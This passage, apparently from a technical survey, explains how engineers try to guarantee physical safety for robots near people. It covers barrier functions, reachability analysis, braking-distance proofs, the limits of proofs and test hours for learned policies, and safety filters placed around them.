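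Engineers usually enforce the condition with a *safety filter*, a program that replaces the proposed command with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. A command that already satisfies it passes through unchanged. Because *ḣ* changes linearly with the command, finding the nearest safe command is a small, standard optimisation problem, which Cosner reports computers can solve hundreds to thousands of times a second. The mathematics is the same whatever produces the proposed command, so the filter can sit behind a neural network. However, the filter considers only the present instant, so if an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its goal, the robot may stop in front of it and stay there.

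The hard part is finding a valid barrier function *h*. A rule such as "don't hit the ground" is easy to write down, but sometimes no controller can keep it. Cosner gives the example of a rock thrown off a cliff, and criticizes theorists who assume they already have a valid barrier function.

### Reachability: which states are already too late

Reachability analysis computes the safe set instead of assuming one. It starts from the states that count as harm and works backwards to find every state from which harm can no longer be avoided. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on the standard method, describes the calculation as a game. One player steers the robot away from harm, while the other sees each move as it is made and chooses disturbances, such as wind or another vehicle's movements, to cause harm. This is a cautious assumption, since wind doesn't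 react to a robot's commands, but it means that a robot that can win the game is safe against any disturbance within the assumed limits. The solution also includes the best evasive command for every state.

For a robot driving at a wall, the game has a solution that fits on one line. If the wall is at distance *p*, the robot's speed is *v* and its hardest braking is *a*, the closest it has to come to the wall is

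*p* − *v*²/2*a*

A robot 2 metres from a wall, moving towards it at 3 metres a second, needs 2.25 metres to stop if it can brake at 2 metres a second squared. Its margin is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25 metres, so it will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a program which checks only the present distance would classify this robot as safe.

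For most robots, no one-line formula solves the game, so a computer divides each state variable into steps and solves the game at every combination. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the number of combinations as *M*ⁿ, for *n* variables with *M* steps each. At 100 steps each, two variables need 10,000 values and six need a trillion, which take up four terabytes at four bytes a value. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and needs 10²⁸ values, far more than any computer can store. A humanoid has several times as many joints and needs even more.

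Derajić says the grid method is practical for at most five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes. For some robots, the problem splits into smaller ones that a computer can solve separately, and Bansal and colleagues describe a drone with ten variables for which this works exactly. Derajić instead trains neural networks to approximate the solution for systems with up to 13 variables. The design ensures that no obstacle the robot has represented ever counts as safe, however inaccurate the network is. Derajić can only test, not prove, whether the network leaves enough room to brake in front of the obstacle.

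### A robot drives towards a person

The braking problem is small enough to solve by hand, even when the obstacle is a person who walks. Let *d* be the gap between them, *v* the robot's speed, *a* its hardest braking and *w* the fastest the person might walk. The robot needs a time *v*/*a* to stop. During that time it travels *v*²/2*a*, and the person may cover *wv*/*a* in its direction. If the designers also want a buffer *d*₀ to be left over, the spare distance is

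*h* = *d* − *d*₀ − *v*²/2*a* − *wv*/*a*

If the robot moves at *v* = 1 metre a second and brakes at *a* = 2 metres a second squared, it travels 0.25 metres while stopping. A person walking towards it at *w* = 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time. With a buffer of *d*₀ = 0.5 metres, *h* reaches zero at a gap of 1.55 metres, and the robot must start braking by then to preserve the buffer. More than half of that gap allows for the person continuing to walk.

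The barrier condition leads to the same result. Suppose first that the person stands still, so *w* = 0 and *h* = *d* − *d*₀ − *v*²/2*a*. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed, so *ḋ* = −*v*. The command *u* is the robot's acceleration, so *v̇* = *u*, and *u* can't go below −*a*. Then

*ḣ* = *ḋ* − *vv̇*/*a* = −*v* − *vu*/*a* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*)

At *h* = 0 the condition requires *ḣ* ≥ 0. Since *v* is positive, the bracket must be zero or less, which means *u* ≤ −*a*. Braking can't exceed *a*, so the only command left is full braking.

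If the person walks towards the robot at full speed, the same steps give *ḣ* = −(*v* + *w*)(1 + *u*/*a*), and full braking is again the only option at the edge. Further out, the condition sets an upper limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ −*a*(1 − *αh*/(*v* + *w*))

With *α* = 2 per second, a robot still moving at 1 metre a second has these limits:

| Gap | Spare distance *h* | What the robot must do |
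|---|---|---|
| 2.85 m | 1.30 m | Stop speeding up |
| 2.20 m | 0.65 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder |
| 1.55 m | 0 | Brake at 2 m/s², the maximum |

A larger *α* would let the robot keep its speed for longer and then brake more abruptly. The smaller and larger values are equally safe under the proof, but a person in front of the robot would probably feel less safe with the larger one.

### At rest when the person arrives

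The robot stops half a second after it starts full braking, with 0.5 metres to spare. If the person keeps walking at 1.6 metres a second, they bump into it 0.3 seconds later. Once the robot has stopped, *h* equals *d* − *d*₀ and falls at the person's walking speed, and the brakes have no speed left to remove. The condition *ḣ* ≥ −*αh* then becomes impossible to meet, so the proof can cover only the time the robot is moving.

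*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves this kind of guarantee with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of a proof. Its formula is the one above without the buffer. The proof covers robots that drive in curves as well as straight lines, and people or vehicles that move in any way below a known top speed. It establishes *passive safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot is standing still. A stronger guarantee requires assumptions about what people will do, because someone faster than the robot can always run into it.

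Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger version, *passive friendly safety*, in which the robot stops early enough for the other party to stop too. The buffer then has to cover that party's reaction and braking. If a walker takes 0.7 seconds to react and then slows down at 2 metres per second squared, they need 1.76 metres to stop, and the robot has to start braking at 2.81 metres instead of 1.55. This protects someone who comes round a corner without looking, as long as they stop once they see the robot, but only the weaker guarantee applies to someone who never looks up.

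A humanoid standing still can also injure someone, since a person who walks into it may make it fall on them.

A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach a destination. To prove that it can cross an intersection, they had to assume that the other party keeps moving at some minimum speed and doesn't stop in the way. That assumption often fails in a shop or hospital corridor, where people frequently stop in the way.

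### Why a proof is also an explanation

Mitsch and colleagues note that tests can reveal faults but can't show that none are left. A proof covers every possible run of a model, though it can't show that the model is realistic. A proof is also useful after an accident, because the theorem specifies the model, the model's numerical bounds and the states that are ruled out. If the robot entered one of those states, at least one assumption was false or the robot was running a different program from the one proved correct.

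Suppose the robot from the example was still moving when it touched someone. It began braking when it measured a gap of 1.55 metres, or never braked at all. An investigator then has a short list to work through:

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Robot's speed at contact | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 2 m/s² | A wet floor halves the braking | 0.31 m/s | Full braking commanded, half achieved |
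| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | A child runs at 3 m/s | 0.13 m/s | The gap closing too fast |
| Braking starts at once | The software takes 0.25 s | 0.18 m/s | A lag between measurement and braking |
| The measured gap is right | The sensor adds 0.7 m | 0.23 m/s | Contact while the sensor still reports a gap |
| The sensors detect the person | The camera misses them | 1 m/s | No person in the log, but one in the video |

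Each failure needs a different repair, and an investigator can use the records to tell the failures apart. Ten thousand test runs without a collision would not have given the investigator this list of possible failures. The method works only if the robot stored those measurements. If it logged only its own position, the investigator could not settle most of the rows.

The explanation is also narrow. It accounts for why the robot braked when it did and why it should never have been moving at contact, but not for why it was driving towards the kitchen.

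### Margins for error and their price

Pagliarani and colleagues list the ways active safety fails: sensors lose track of people, predictions of human motion turn out wrong, models don't match the machine, feedback arrives late, or the filter finds no acceptable command in time. These failures are close to those in the table above, and that overlap is a serious objection to relying on proofs. Such failures happen every day in kitchens and on pavements. Cosner concedes that exact models, exact measurements and accurate perception are rare in robotics.

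The usual reply is to build the errors into the proof. If the reaction delay is *ε* and the robot may still be speeding up at a rate *A* during it, Mitsch and colleagues add this term to the braking distance:

(*A*/*a* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *ε*(*v* + *w*))

The second bracket is how far the gap can close during the delay. The first accounts for the speed that the robot gains in that time and then has to lose by braking. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and *A* = 1 metre per second squared, the term comes to 1.02 metres, so the robot has to start braking at 2.57 metres. Braking at that distance gives the same guarantee as before the delay was included.

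An error can have a known maximum even when nobody can describe it that exactly. Cosner proves that if a disturbance changes *ḣ* by at most *D*, then in the simplest case *h* never falls below −*D*/*α*. If the person walks 0.4 metres a second faster than assumed and *α* = 2, the robot oversteps its limit by at most 0.2 metres, which is within the half-metre buffer.

That result requires the robot to brake harder than planned once *h* is negative, but in the example the brakes are already at their maximum when *h* reaches zero. The engineer therefore has to keep some braking in reserve, for instance by planning for 1.5 metres per second squared when the brakes can deliver 2. This moves the braking point from 1.55 to 1.90 metres.

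If a child runs at 3 metres a second, a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 1 metre a second squared, and the robot holds its speed during a delay of 0.25 seconds, the braking point moves out to 5 metres, more than the length of many kitchens. Slowing the robot to 0.2 metres a second reduces that distance to 1.92 metres, but the robot then needs 25 seconds to cross a five-metre room. Derajić notes that worst-case assumptions are a known reason why robots freeze in dense crowds, since every direction might lead to a collision. Cosner accepts this drawback for some uses and for others replaces the absolute guarantee with one that holds with a stated probability. The robot can then move more freely, but its maker has to decide how often a violation is tolerable.

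Margins work for errors of a known size, but not when the camera misses a person entirely. The robot in the last row of the table drives on at full speed, and a 2-metre buffer would have made no difference. Designers can reduce the problem by treating every place the sensors can't see as if someone might step out of it, which slows the robot further. That helps at blind corners, but not when the software mistakes a person in plain view for furniture.

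Margins also don't solve the problem of conflicting constraints. A humanoid may need to brake hard to avoid a person ahead while its balance permits only gentle braking, so that no command satisfies both constraints. Derajić says the usual practice is to let the filter violate the barrier condition slightly, with a penalty for doing so. The filter then always produces a command, but the guarantee applies only while the violation is exactly zero. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend building safety into the planner, because a filter that acts only at the boundary is more likely to be left with no safe command. For the humanoid, that would mean walking more slowly whenever people are near.

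### Hazards that depend on meaning

Everything so far has concerned positions, speeds and forces. Sinha and colleagues call this *physical safety* and define it as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of an unsafe set of physical states. They distinguish it from *semantic safety*, which depends on what things are and what people do with them. A robot may move slowly, touch nobody and satisfy every formula in this section, yet still be semantically unsafe. The paper's examples include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater.

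To write the peanut rule as a barrier function, one could set *h* to 1 when the dish is safe for the guest and to −1 when it isn't. But this *h* jumps between the two values, so the robot doesn't approach the edge at a rate that the condition *ḣ* ≥ −*αh* could limit. The state would also have to include the ingredients of the sauce and the guest's medical history, neither of which the robot's sensors measure. The harm also comes minutes later, perhaps after the robot has left the room. Even if an engineer solved these problems for peanuts, the blueberry and the blanket would each need its own rule, and Sinha and colleagues consider a complete list of such rules infeasible.

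They also argue that the two kinds of safety differ by degree, depending on how much context a judgement needs and how long the harm takes to appear. The household knife falls in between, because once the robot has recognised it, keeping the blade half a metre from people is an ordinary distance constraint. This suggests a way to recover some of the missing guarantees: one program interprets the scene and translates what it finds into forbidden regions, and a controller built on control theory keeps the robot out of them.

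Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built such a system for a wheeled robot. A person says something like "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A neural network that matches words to images draws a box around that area in the camera picture. The software then projects the box onto the floor plan and adds it to the forbidden states. A reachability calculation updates the safe set, starting from the previous solution to save time. This calculation is feasible because the robot's model has only three variables, two for position and one for heading.

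The researchers compared four versions of the robot in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area to avoid and the other with an expensive rug. Only the version with both the spoken rule and the reachability filter avoided the walls and furniture and followed the person's wishes. The versions without the spoken rule drove through the forbidden areas, which a mapping program classifies as free floor. The version with the rule but no filter hit an obstacle in one home and drove over the rug in the other. In a test with a physical robot and caution tape, the full system again kept out of the forbidden area and reached its goal in 26 seconds, while the version without the rule went through the tape and took 18 seconds.

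The size of the area the network marked depended heavily on how the person worded the rule. When the person said "floormat and weights", the network marked 0.83 times the true area, so it may have left part of the mat unprotected. When the person said "exercise station", it marked four times the true area, covering most of the room. Updating the safe set took 3 seconds in one test, twice as long as the whole encounter in the example of the person 1.5 metres away. When the instruction came too late, the robot entered the area and could only leave it as fast as possible. Spoken rules of this kind suit a rug or a wet floor that someone points out in advance, but they are too slow for a toddler who has just crawled into the robot's path.

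The method also works only for hazards that can be described as a region the robot should stay out of, which excludes hazards such as a peanut allergy. The reachability calculation is rigorous, but it starts from a box that a neural network draws, and nobody has proved that the network draws it in the right place.

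## Why learned policies do not come with the same guarantees

Engineers use neural networks anyway, because for many tasks nobody knows another way. No usable equation predicts how a crumpled towel will hang when a gripper lifts one corner, and no programmer can list every way a stranger might arrange a living room. In *imitation learning*, engineers instead record people steering the robot through a task and train a network to produce similar movements. To teach the robot a new chore, they record new examples.

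Hand-written control takes a lot of work even for simple jobs. Kemple (2025), in *Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, set up an arm with conventional software to put coloured blocks on a sheet of paper. Kemple had to update the arm's path whenever the table layout changed, and recalibrate the whole system if the camera was bumped. A policy trained to copy examples avoids much of this work, but it lacks the equations that proofs in control theory start from.

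### Nothing for a proof to refer to

The braking proof needed a state, an equation for how the state changes, and a safe set. Engineers still have the first two for the robot's own body, since most arms behave like rigid links whose motion they can calculate. They have neither for everything else in the room, which reaches the policy as a camera image.

Derajić put the practical limit of the grid method for reachability at five or six variables, and a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600. An even greater difficulty is stating the theorem to be proved. For a theorem such as "the robot brakes whenever a toddler is in front of it", an engineer would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a toddler. Engineers use neural networks to recognise toddlers because they can't write that definition.

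The safe set is just as hard to write down, because many household hazards depend on what things are and what they mean. Training data doesn't solve this problem. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that real-world data rarely contains catastrophes, so a policy has the fewest examples of the worst situations.

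Training a policy on safe demonstrations does not guarantee that it will act safely. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) tested this on a real arm that played air hockey. They took Octo, a general-purpose learned policy, and trained it further on the play of an expert program that kept the arm within its limits and off the table. Octo still broke the limits badly, and its violations grew as training went on. The arm stayed within the limits only when the researchers added a separate safety layer, which required the robot's state, its equation of motion and a formula for each limit. This information would be much harder to supply for a kitchen than for an air hockey table.

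### Small errors that grow

The air hockey result is less surprising given what researchers call *compounding error*. A policy learns from situations that the demonstrator got into. If the robot drifts a centimetre to the left, its camera images differ slightly from any in the training data. The next command is then likely to be a little worse, and the robot drifts further.

The classical analysis, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2010, counts each step as right or wrong. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability *p* at each step while it is still in familiar situations, and assume the worst: after the first mistake, every later step goes wrong too. In a task of *H* steps, a mistake at the first step spoils all *H* of them, a mistake at the second spoils *H* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

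*pH* + *p*(*H* − 1) + … + *p* = *pH*(*H* + 1)/2

which is never more than *pH*². If *p* is 0.1%, a task of 100 steps has at most about 5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has at most 20. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the damage, which is unpleasant but manageable.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show why this reassurance doesn't carry over to robots. A chess program can choose the same move as an expert, but a robot's command is a number, such as a joint speed, that a network will almost never reproduce exactly. The classical count therefore treats every step as a mistake, so *p* is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. It is more useful to ask how fast the size of the error grows.

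In the worst case, the error of a policy learned from demonstrations grows exponentially with the number of steps. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in some tasks, the error during execution grows at least in proportion to 1.05^*H* over *H* steps, up to a cap, however small it was on the demonstrations. This happens even though the machines in these tasks recover from any nudge when left alone. The result holds for any smooth policy that chooses its command from the present state alone, with at most some fixed random noise added. An error of a tenth of a millimetre that grew at exactly this rate would reach 13 millimetres after 100 steps and 1.7 metres after 200.

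A simplified example shows how copying an expert can destabilise such a machine. Let *x* be how far the robot has strayed and *u* its corrective command. The robot might be either of two machines:

Machine A: next *x* = 0.5*x* + *u*

Machine B: next *x* = 0.5*x* − *u*

With no command, *x* halves at every step on both machines. The expert on machine A uses *u* = −0.55*x*, which leaves −0.05*x* and removes the error almost at once. The same rule on machine B makes the next error 0.5*x* + 0.55*x* = 1.05*x*, so the error grows by 5% at every step. It is impossible to tell from recordings of an expert who never strays which machine the robot is. Doing nothing would be safe on either machine, but in the full proof, which links this direction of movement to others, a policy that did nothing would fail to copy the expert's visible behaviour.

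The theorem describes the worst case, which engineers can sometimes avoid. Simchowitz and colleagues show that simple imitation works if the demonstrations are varied enough to include many small deviations and their corrections. Another remedy is to let a partly trained policy act and have the expert supply the right command for each situation it gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) analyses this method, called DAgger. A heavy robot will make mistakes while training this way, so it should preferably practise in simulation. Figure's balance network also learned by trial and error in simulation, so the theorem, which covers only learning from recordings, does not apply to it. This difference matters for humanoids, which are unstable without active control. For such machines, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method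 based only on recordings can avoid exponential growth of errors in the worst case.

The most common remedy is to predict actions in chunks. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with choosing one action at a time on Libero, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. On the Libero-10 group of tasks, the single-action policy succeeded in 19.8% of attempts and the chunking policy in 88.7%.

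Chunks help partly because later actions in a chunk rely on an older image, from before the robot had drifted so far. They also help with pauses. People who opened a drawer in the demonstrations paused at the handle, and the image hardly changed during the pause, so a policy that uses only the present image has no cue for when to end it. Lazzati and colleagues calculate that chunks of *k* actions reduce worst-case error growth from 2^*H* to (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*). For 100 steps and chunks of ten, growth falls from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still enormous. But if the commands are target positions for the arm, as they often are, the error grows only with the square of *H*, and chunks divide it by *k*. Exponential growth is therefore a reason to distrust promises about learned policies in general, but it does not predict how every arm will behave.

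This remedy can delay the robot's reactions, and success rates don't measure that delay. The robot ignores new images while it carries out a chunk. If it executes ten actions at an assumed 20 a second, it may not begin to react for half a second when someone steps in front of it just after a chunk begins. In the earlier example, where a robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second, that adds 1.3 metres to a braking distance of 1.55 metres. If a separate sensor triggers the brakes instead, the person's safety depends on that sensor and the brakes rather than on the policy.

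### Proving something about the network itself

Even without a definition of a toddler, an engineer can try to prove a narrower statement about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. The leading method is *bound propagation*, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains in a tutorial.

Suppose the network sets a robot's speed *v* from its distance *x* to the nearest person:

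*v* = 0.2 + 0.4 *r*(*x* − 1) − 0.4 *r*(*x* − 2)

The function *r*, called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The engineer wants to prove that *v* never exceeds 0.63 metres a second, the limit from the chest calculation, at any distance from 0 to 3 metres. A graph would show whether this is true, but nobody can graph a network with thousands of inputs and units, so a program checks this in stages.

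It can first find the range of each unit separately. *r*(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 2, and *r*(*x* − 2) lies between 0 and 1. Combining the largest value of the first with the smallest value of the second gives *v* ≤ 0.2 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.0, which is too high to prove anything. This combination is impossible, because the first unit reaches 2 only at 3 metres, where the second equals 1.

To keep track of such connections, the program replaces each unit with a straight line that is certain to lie on the safe side of it. Over this range *r*(*x* − 1) is never above 2*x*/3, and *r*(*x* − 2) is never below *s*(*x* − 2) for any slope *s* between 0 and 1. The program is free to choose the slope that gives the best result, here 2/3:

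*v* ≤ 0.2 + 0.4(2*x*/3) − 0.4(2/3)(*x* − 2) = 0.73

The terms with *x* cancel, and the bound has improved from 1.0 to 0.73, but it is still above the limit.

The program then cuts the range in half and tries again. From 0 to 1.5 metres, the second unit is zero and the first is at most *x*/3, so *v* is at most 0.4. From 1.5 to 3 metres, the first unit is exactly *x* − 1 and the second is at least *x* − 2, so *v* is at most 0.6. Both bounds are below 0.63, which completes the proof. In a deeper network, the program works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, until it has a single line in terms of the input. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

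The number of pieces makes this difficult. Each unit whose input could be either positive or negative over the range can create two cases to check. Seven such units give up to 128 combinations, and fifty can give more than 10¹⁵. Good bounds eliminate most combinations early, but the worst-case number doubles with each such unit.

Verifying a robot's network is harder because the network runs repeatedly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes *open-loop* verification, such as proving that a classifier still labels an image correctly after someone adds noise, from *closed-loop* verification, where the network controls a machine over time. In the closed loop, any slack in the bounds after one step widens the range of states that the verification program must consider at the next.

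*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares six verification programs on twelve standard closed-loop problems. Four of the twelve requirements did not hold. The researchers' own program, CLIPPER, proved six of the other eight, including every one that any other program proved. The parameter counts below follow from the networks' layer sizes.

| What the network controls | Variables in the state | Parameters, roughly | CLIPPER's result |
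|---|---|---|---|
| A car that follows another | 6 | 1,800 | Proved in 0.5 seconds |
| The orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 9,000 | Proved in 3.5 seconds |
| A cart with a rotating stabiliser | 4 | 21,000 | Proved in 0.7 seconds |
| A drone with four rotors | 12 | 9,300 | Not proved |
| A docking spacecraft | 4 | 68,000 | Not proved |

The largest controller that any of the programs certified was the cart's. OpenVLA, a widely used open VLA, has 7 billion parameters, over 300,000 times as many, and Figure's balance network has 10 million, nearly 500 times as many. The number of state variables is also an obstacle. The drone's network is less than half the size of the cart's, but the drone has three times as many state variables, and a humanoid has several times more than the drone. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using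 Linear Bound Propagation*, identify the same two bottlenecks for barrier functions that are themselves neural networks.

The proofs also cover only a narrow range of conditions. The proof for the car covers five seconds, during which the car in front brakes, and applies only when the starting gap is between 79 and 100 metres.

Verification is nevertheless getting faster quickly. In one problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds to verify a 500-unit network that parks a simple car, while an older program took four and a half hours. Engineers can also make networks easier to check. In two problems with the same robot and network size, CLIPPER was eight times faster at verifying the network that its designers had trained to resist small disturbances. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes a way to train a controller together with the evidence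 for its stability. These methods still can't verify a network with billions of parameters, but they make small, purpose-built networks a realistic choice for the layer that has to be trustworthy.

Cameras add a difficulty that faster computers won't remove. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak on an emergency braking system that relies on camera images. Since nobody can list every possible image of an obstacle, a second neural network generated the images from the distance and four small random numbers. Even a complete proof would therefore cover only the images this network can produce, which may not include those taken through a muddy lens. Even with this restriction, 38.7% of the combinations of distance and speed were neither proved safe nor shown to crash.

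Akinwande and colleagues point out that some of these cases need no analysis of the network. The network can only output no braking or full braking, and drag slows the vehicle either way, so if the obstacle is farther away than the vehicle could coast, the vehicle won't hit it whatever the network does. An engineer who can ensure that physics alone prevents a crash doesn't have to understand the policy.

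### What test hours can show

When proof is out of reach, a maker can still run the robot for a long time and count failures. This gives statistical evidence, and how strong it is follows from a short calculation. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at an average rate of *λ* an hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*λn*). If *λ* were so high that this probability fell below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck. Setting *e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives

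*λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* hours without a failure, then, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

Agility Robotics has logged more than 65,000 hours with its humanoid Digit at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). That figure covers all hours of operation, whether or not failures occurred. Even if there had been no dangerous failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is one failure in about 22,000 hours. At that rate, a robot working eight hours a day would have a dangerous failure about every seven and a half years, and a fleet of a thousand would have one about every three days.

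To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, the maker would need 3 million hours without a failure, 46 times Digit's total. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A large fleet could accumulate these hours quickly. If the 38,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the past year were all the same model and worked eight hours a day, they would run for 3 million hours in ten days. But the maker would then be collecting the evidence after the sale, from the customers the evidence was meant to protect.

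The bound also applies only to the robot that produced it, under the conditions in which that robot ran. Agility's earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. The Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, has new legs, sensors and software, and is meant to work near people without barriers. An arm that swings wildly behind a plexiglass barrier hurts nobody and may never be recorded as a dangerous failure. Agility therefore starts with close to zero relevant hours for estimating how often a Digit 5 will injure a co-worker.

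The same is true, strictly speaking, after every software update. A maker can argue that a small correction to hand-written code leaves most of the old evidence valid, because engineers can see which functions changed. Retraining a network may change any of its parameters, and nobody can identify which behaviours stayed the same. A company that retrains its policy every month would need more than 4,000 robots running around the clock to collect 3 million hours on each version before the next one replaces it.

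Simulation is cheaper, but the same statistical limit applies. Cai, Fan and Bak ran 5,000 simulations for each small range of distances and speeds in the braking study. If none of the 5,000 ends in a crash, the true crash probability could still be as high as 0.06%, and that limit holds only for the conditions simulated.

### Two control systems on one arm

Direct comparisons between learned and conventional control are rare, so Kemple's experiment is useful despite its small size. Kemple ran two control systems in turn on the same six-jointed arm, camera and onboard computer. The conventional system located a block by its colour and depth and followed programmed movements. The learned system was the published OpenVLA model, used without further training and with the camera placed to match the model's training data as closely as possible. Each system had ten attempts at putting a block on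 a dot.

| | Conventional system | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average error in placing the block | 3.24 mm | 54.37 mm |
| Average time | 14.09 s | 64.22 s |

The success rates are almost useless for comparing reliability, because ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and nine out of ten with one of up to 39%. The differences in precision and speed are too large to be due to chance. OpenVLA was also sensitive to wording. "Put block onto paper dot" usually worked, but a longer instruction for much the same task led to hesitation and poor grasps.

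For someone near the arm, the way OpenVLA failed matters more than its average error. In one attempt, the arm lifted the block, then moved erratically over the paper for several seconds before letting go. In the failed attempt, it kept opening and closing its gripper without the block, in no discernible pattern. The policy could not detect when it had finished, so Kemple stopped it after 80 steps, or about 160 seconds. The arm therefore received a command about every two seconds, and a person walking briskly covers 3.2 metres in that time.

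OpenVLA dates from 2024, and newer policies are faster and more capable, so the experiment is poor evidence of what learned policies can do in late 2026. It better supports the claim that even a high success rate leaves out most of what a bystander would want to predict.

### What the benchmarks count

Most published scores for VLAs are also success rates. In Lazzati and colleagues' tests, an attempt succeeds once it reaches the task's goal. Their chunking policy scored 96.5% on the Libero-Goal tasks, but a simulated arm that knocked over a vase on its way to the goal could score the same as one that moved carefully.

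*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research up to April 2026 and found a shortage of safety benchmarks for robots that handle objects. Existing benchmarks measure different things. Some screen a robot's plan before it moves, some count only successes without a safety violation, and others measure how well a robot detects trouble, recovers from it or controls its contact forces. A good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the others. For example, a policy might reject every dangerous instruction in a written test and still make the robot press too hard when handing over a cup.

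The survey distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from trials that only suggest a method is safe. It warns against treating task success as evidence of safety. It finds formal support weakest for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as helping someone dress, which are the tasks people most want household robots to do.

### The case for learned policies

A conventional robot is not necessarily safer in practice. Kemple's conventional system measured the block's position only once, before the arm moved, so if the gripper nudged the block, the arm carried on without adjusting. Sometimes the camera data arrived late and the arm never started. OpenVLA took in new images as it moved, and in one attempt it missed the block, tried again and succeeded. Around people, a robot that can respond to unexpected events may prevent injuries that a precise but inflexible program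 would cause.

Classical proofs also tend to cover only part of the robot. The program that kept a wheeled robot away from caution tape represented the robot with three numbers, and a proof about those numbers does not cover an arm that sticks out from the robot's side.

Suppose engineers have proved that one robot will always be at rest when it touches a person its camera has detected, but the camera misses one person in 10,000. Another robot uses a learned policy with no such proof, and it fails to stop, for any reason, once in 50,000 encounters. In a million encounters, the first robot runs into 100 people and the second into 20, so a pedestrian should prefer the second. But an engineer can guarantee more about the first, and an investigator can much more easily find out what went wrong with it.

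These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones, because accident records do not include the number of encounters with people or hours spent near them. Without those counts, nobody can show whether learned policies have more or fewer accidents.

An engineer may not have to choose between the two robots, however. In the air hockey experiment, the learned policy still decided how to hit the puck, and it scored more often with the safety layer than without it.

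## Safety filters and monitors placed around learned policies

The air hockey layer is a compromise in which a large network proposes each movement and a small program, which engineers can check, determines whether the motors receive it.

Kim and colleagues argue that the safety filter has to stay outside the network. Training a policy to behave safely improves what it usually does, but when the training fails, nothing stops a bad command from reaching the motors. They want a check that the policy can't bypass and that engineers can test and update separately. This also eases the problem of software updates. If the filter makes no assumptions about the policy, a proof about the filter still holds after the policy is retrained.

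### One cycle of a filter

Suppose a policy moves a robot's hand across a kitchen counter where someone is chopping vegetables. The filter must keep the hand at least 20 centimetres from the person's forearm. The hand is now 30 centimetres away, so the spare distance *h* is 10 centimetres. With *α* = 2 per second, the barrier condition lets *h* shrink by at most 20 centimetres per second.

The policy outputs a command to move the hand towards the forearm at 0.5 metres a second and sideways at 0.2. The approach is 0.3 metres a second too fast, so the filter calculates the nearest permitted command, which is 0.2 towards the forearm and 0.2 sideways. The sideways speed stays the same because sideways motion doesn't close the gap. The motors carry out the new command, the sensors measure the gap again, and the cycle repeats.

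If the person now reaches towards the hand at 0.5 metres a second, the hand has to back away at 0.3 metres a second. But if there is a cupboard 5 centimetres behind the hand, the same condition limits the retreat to 0.1 metres a second, so no command satisfies both constraints.

| Situation | Permitted speed towards the person | What the motors receive |
|---|---|---|
| The person keeps still | At most 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s towards, 0.2 m/s sideways |
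| The person reaches in | At most −0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s away, 0.2 m/s sideways |
| The person reaches in, with a cupboard behind the hand | At most −0.3 m/s for the person, at least −0.1 m/s for the cupboard | The fallback |

An arm bolted to the counter usually brakes as a fallback, so the person may still bump into its stationary hand. A designer could instead let the robot scrape the cupboard, since protecting the person's forearm matters more. In *Rethinking Robot Safety*, Chen (2026) develops a method for such conflicts and tests it on a real humanoid in cluttered surroundings, where many parts of the robot's body can collide with something at once.

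### AEGIS: finding the obstacle from a picture

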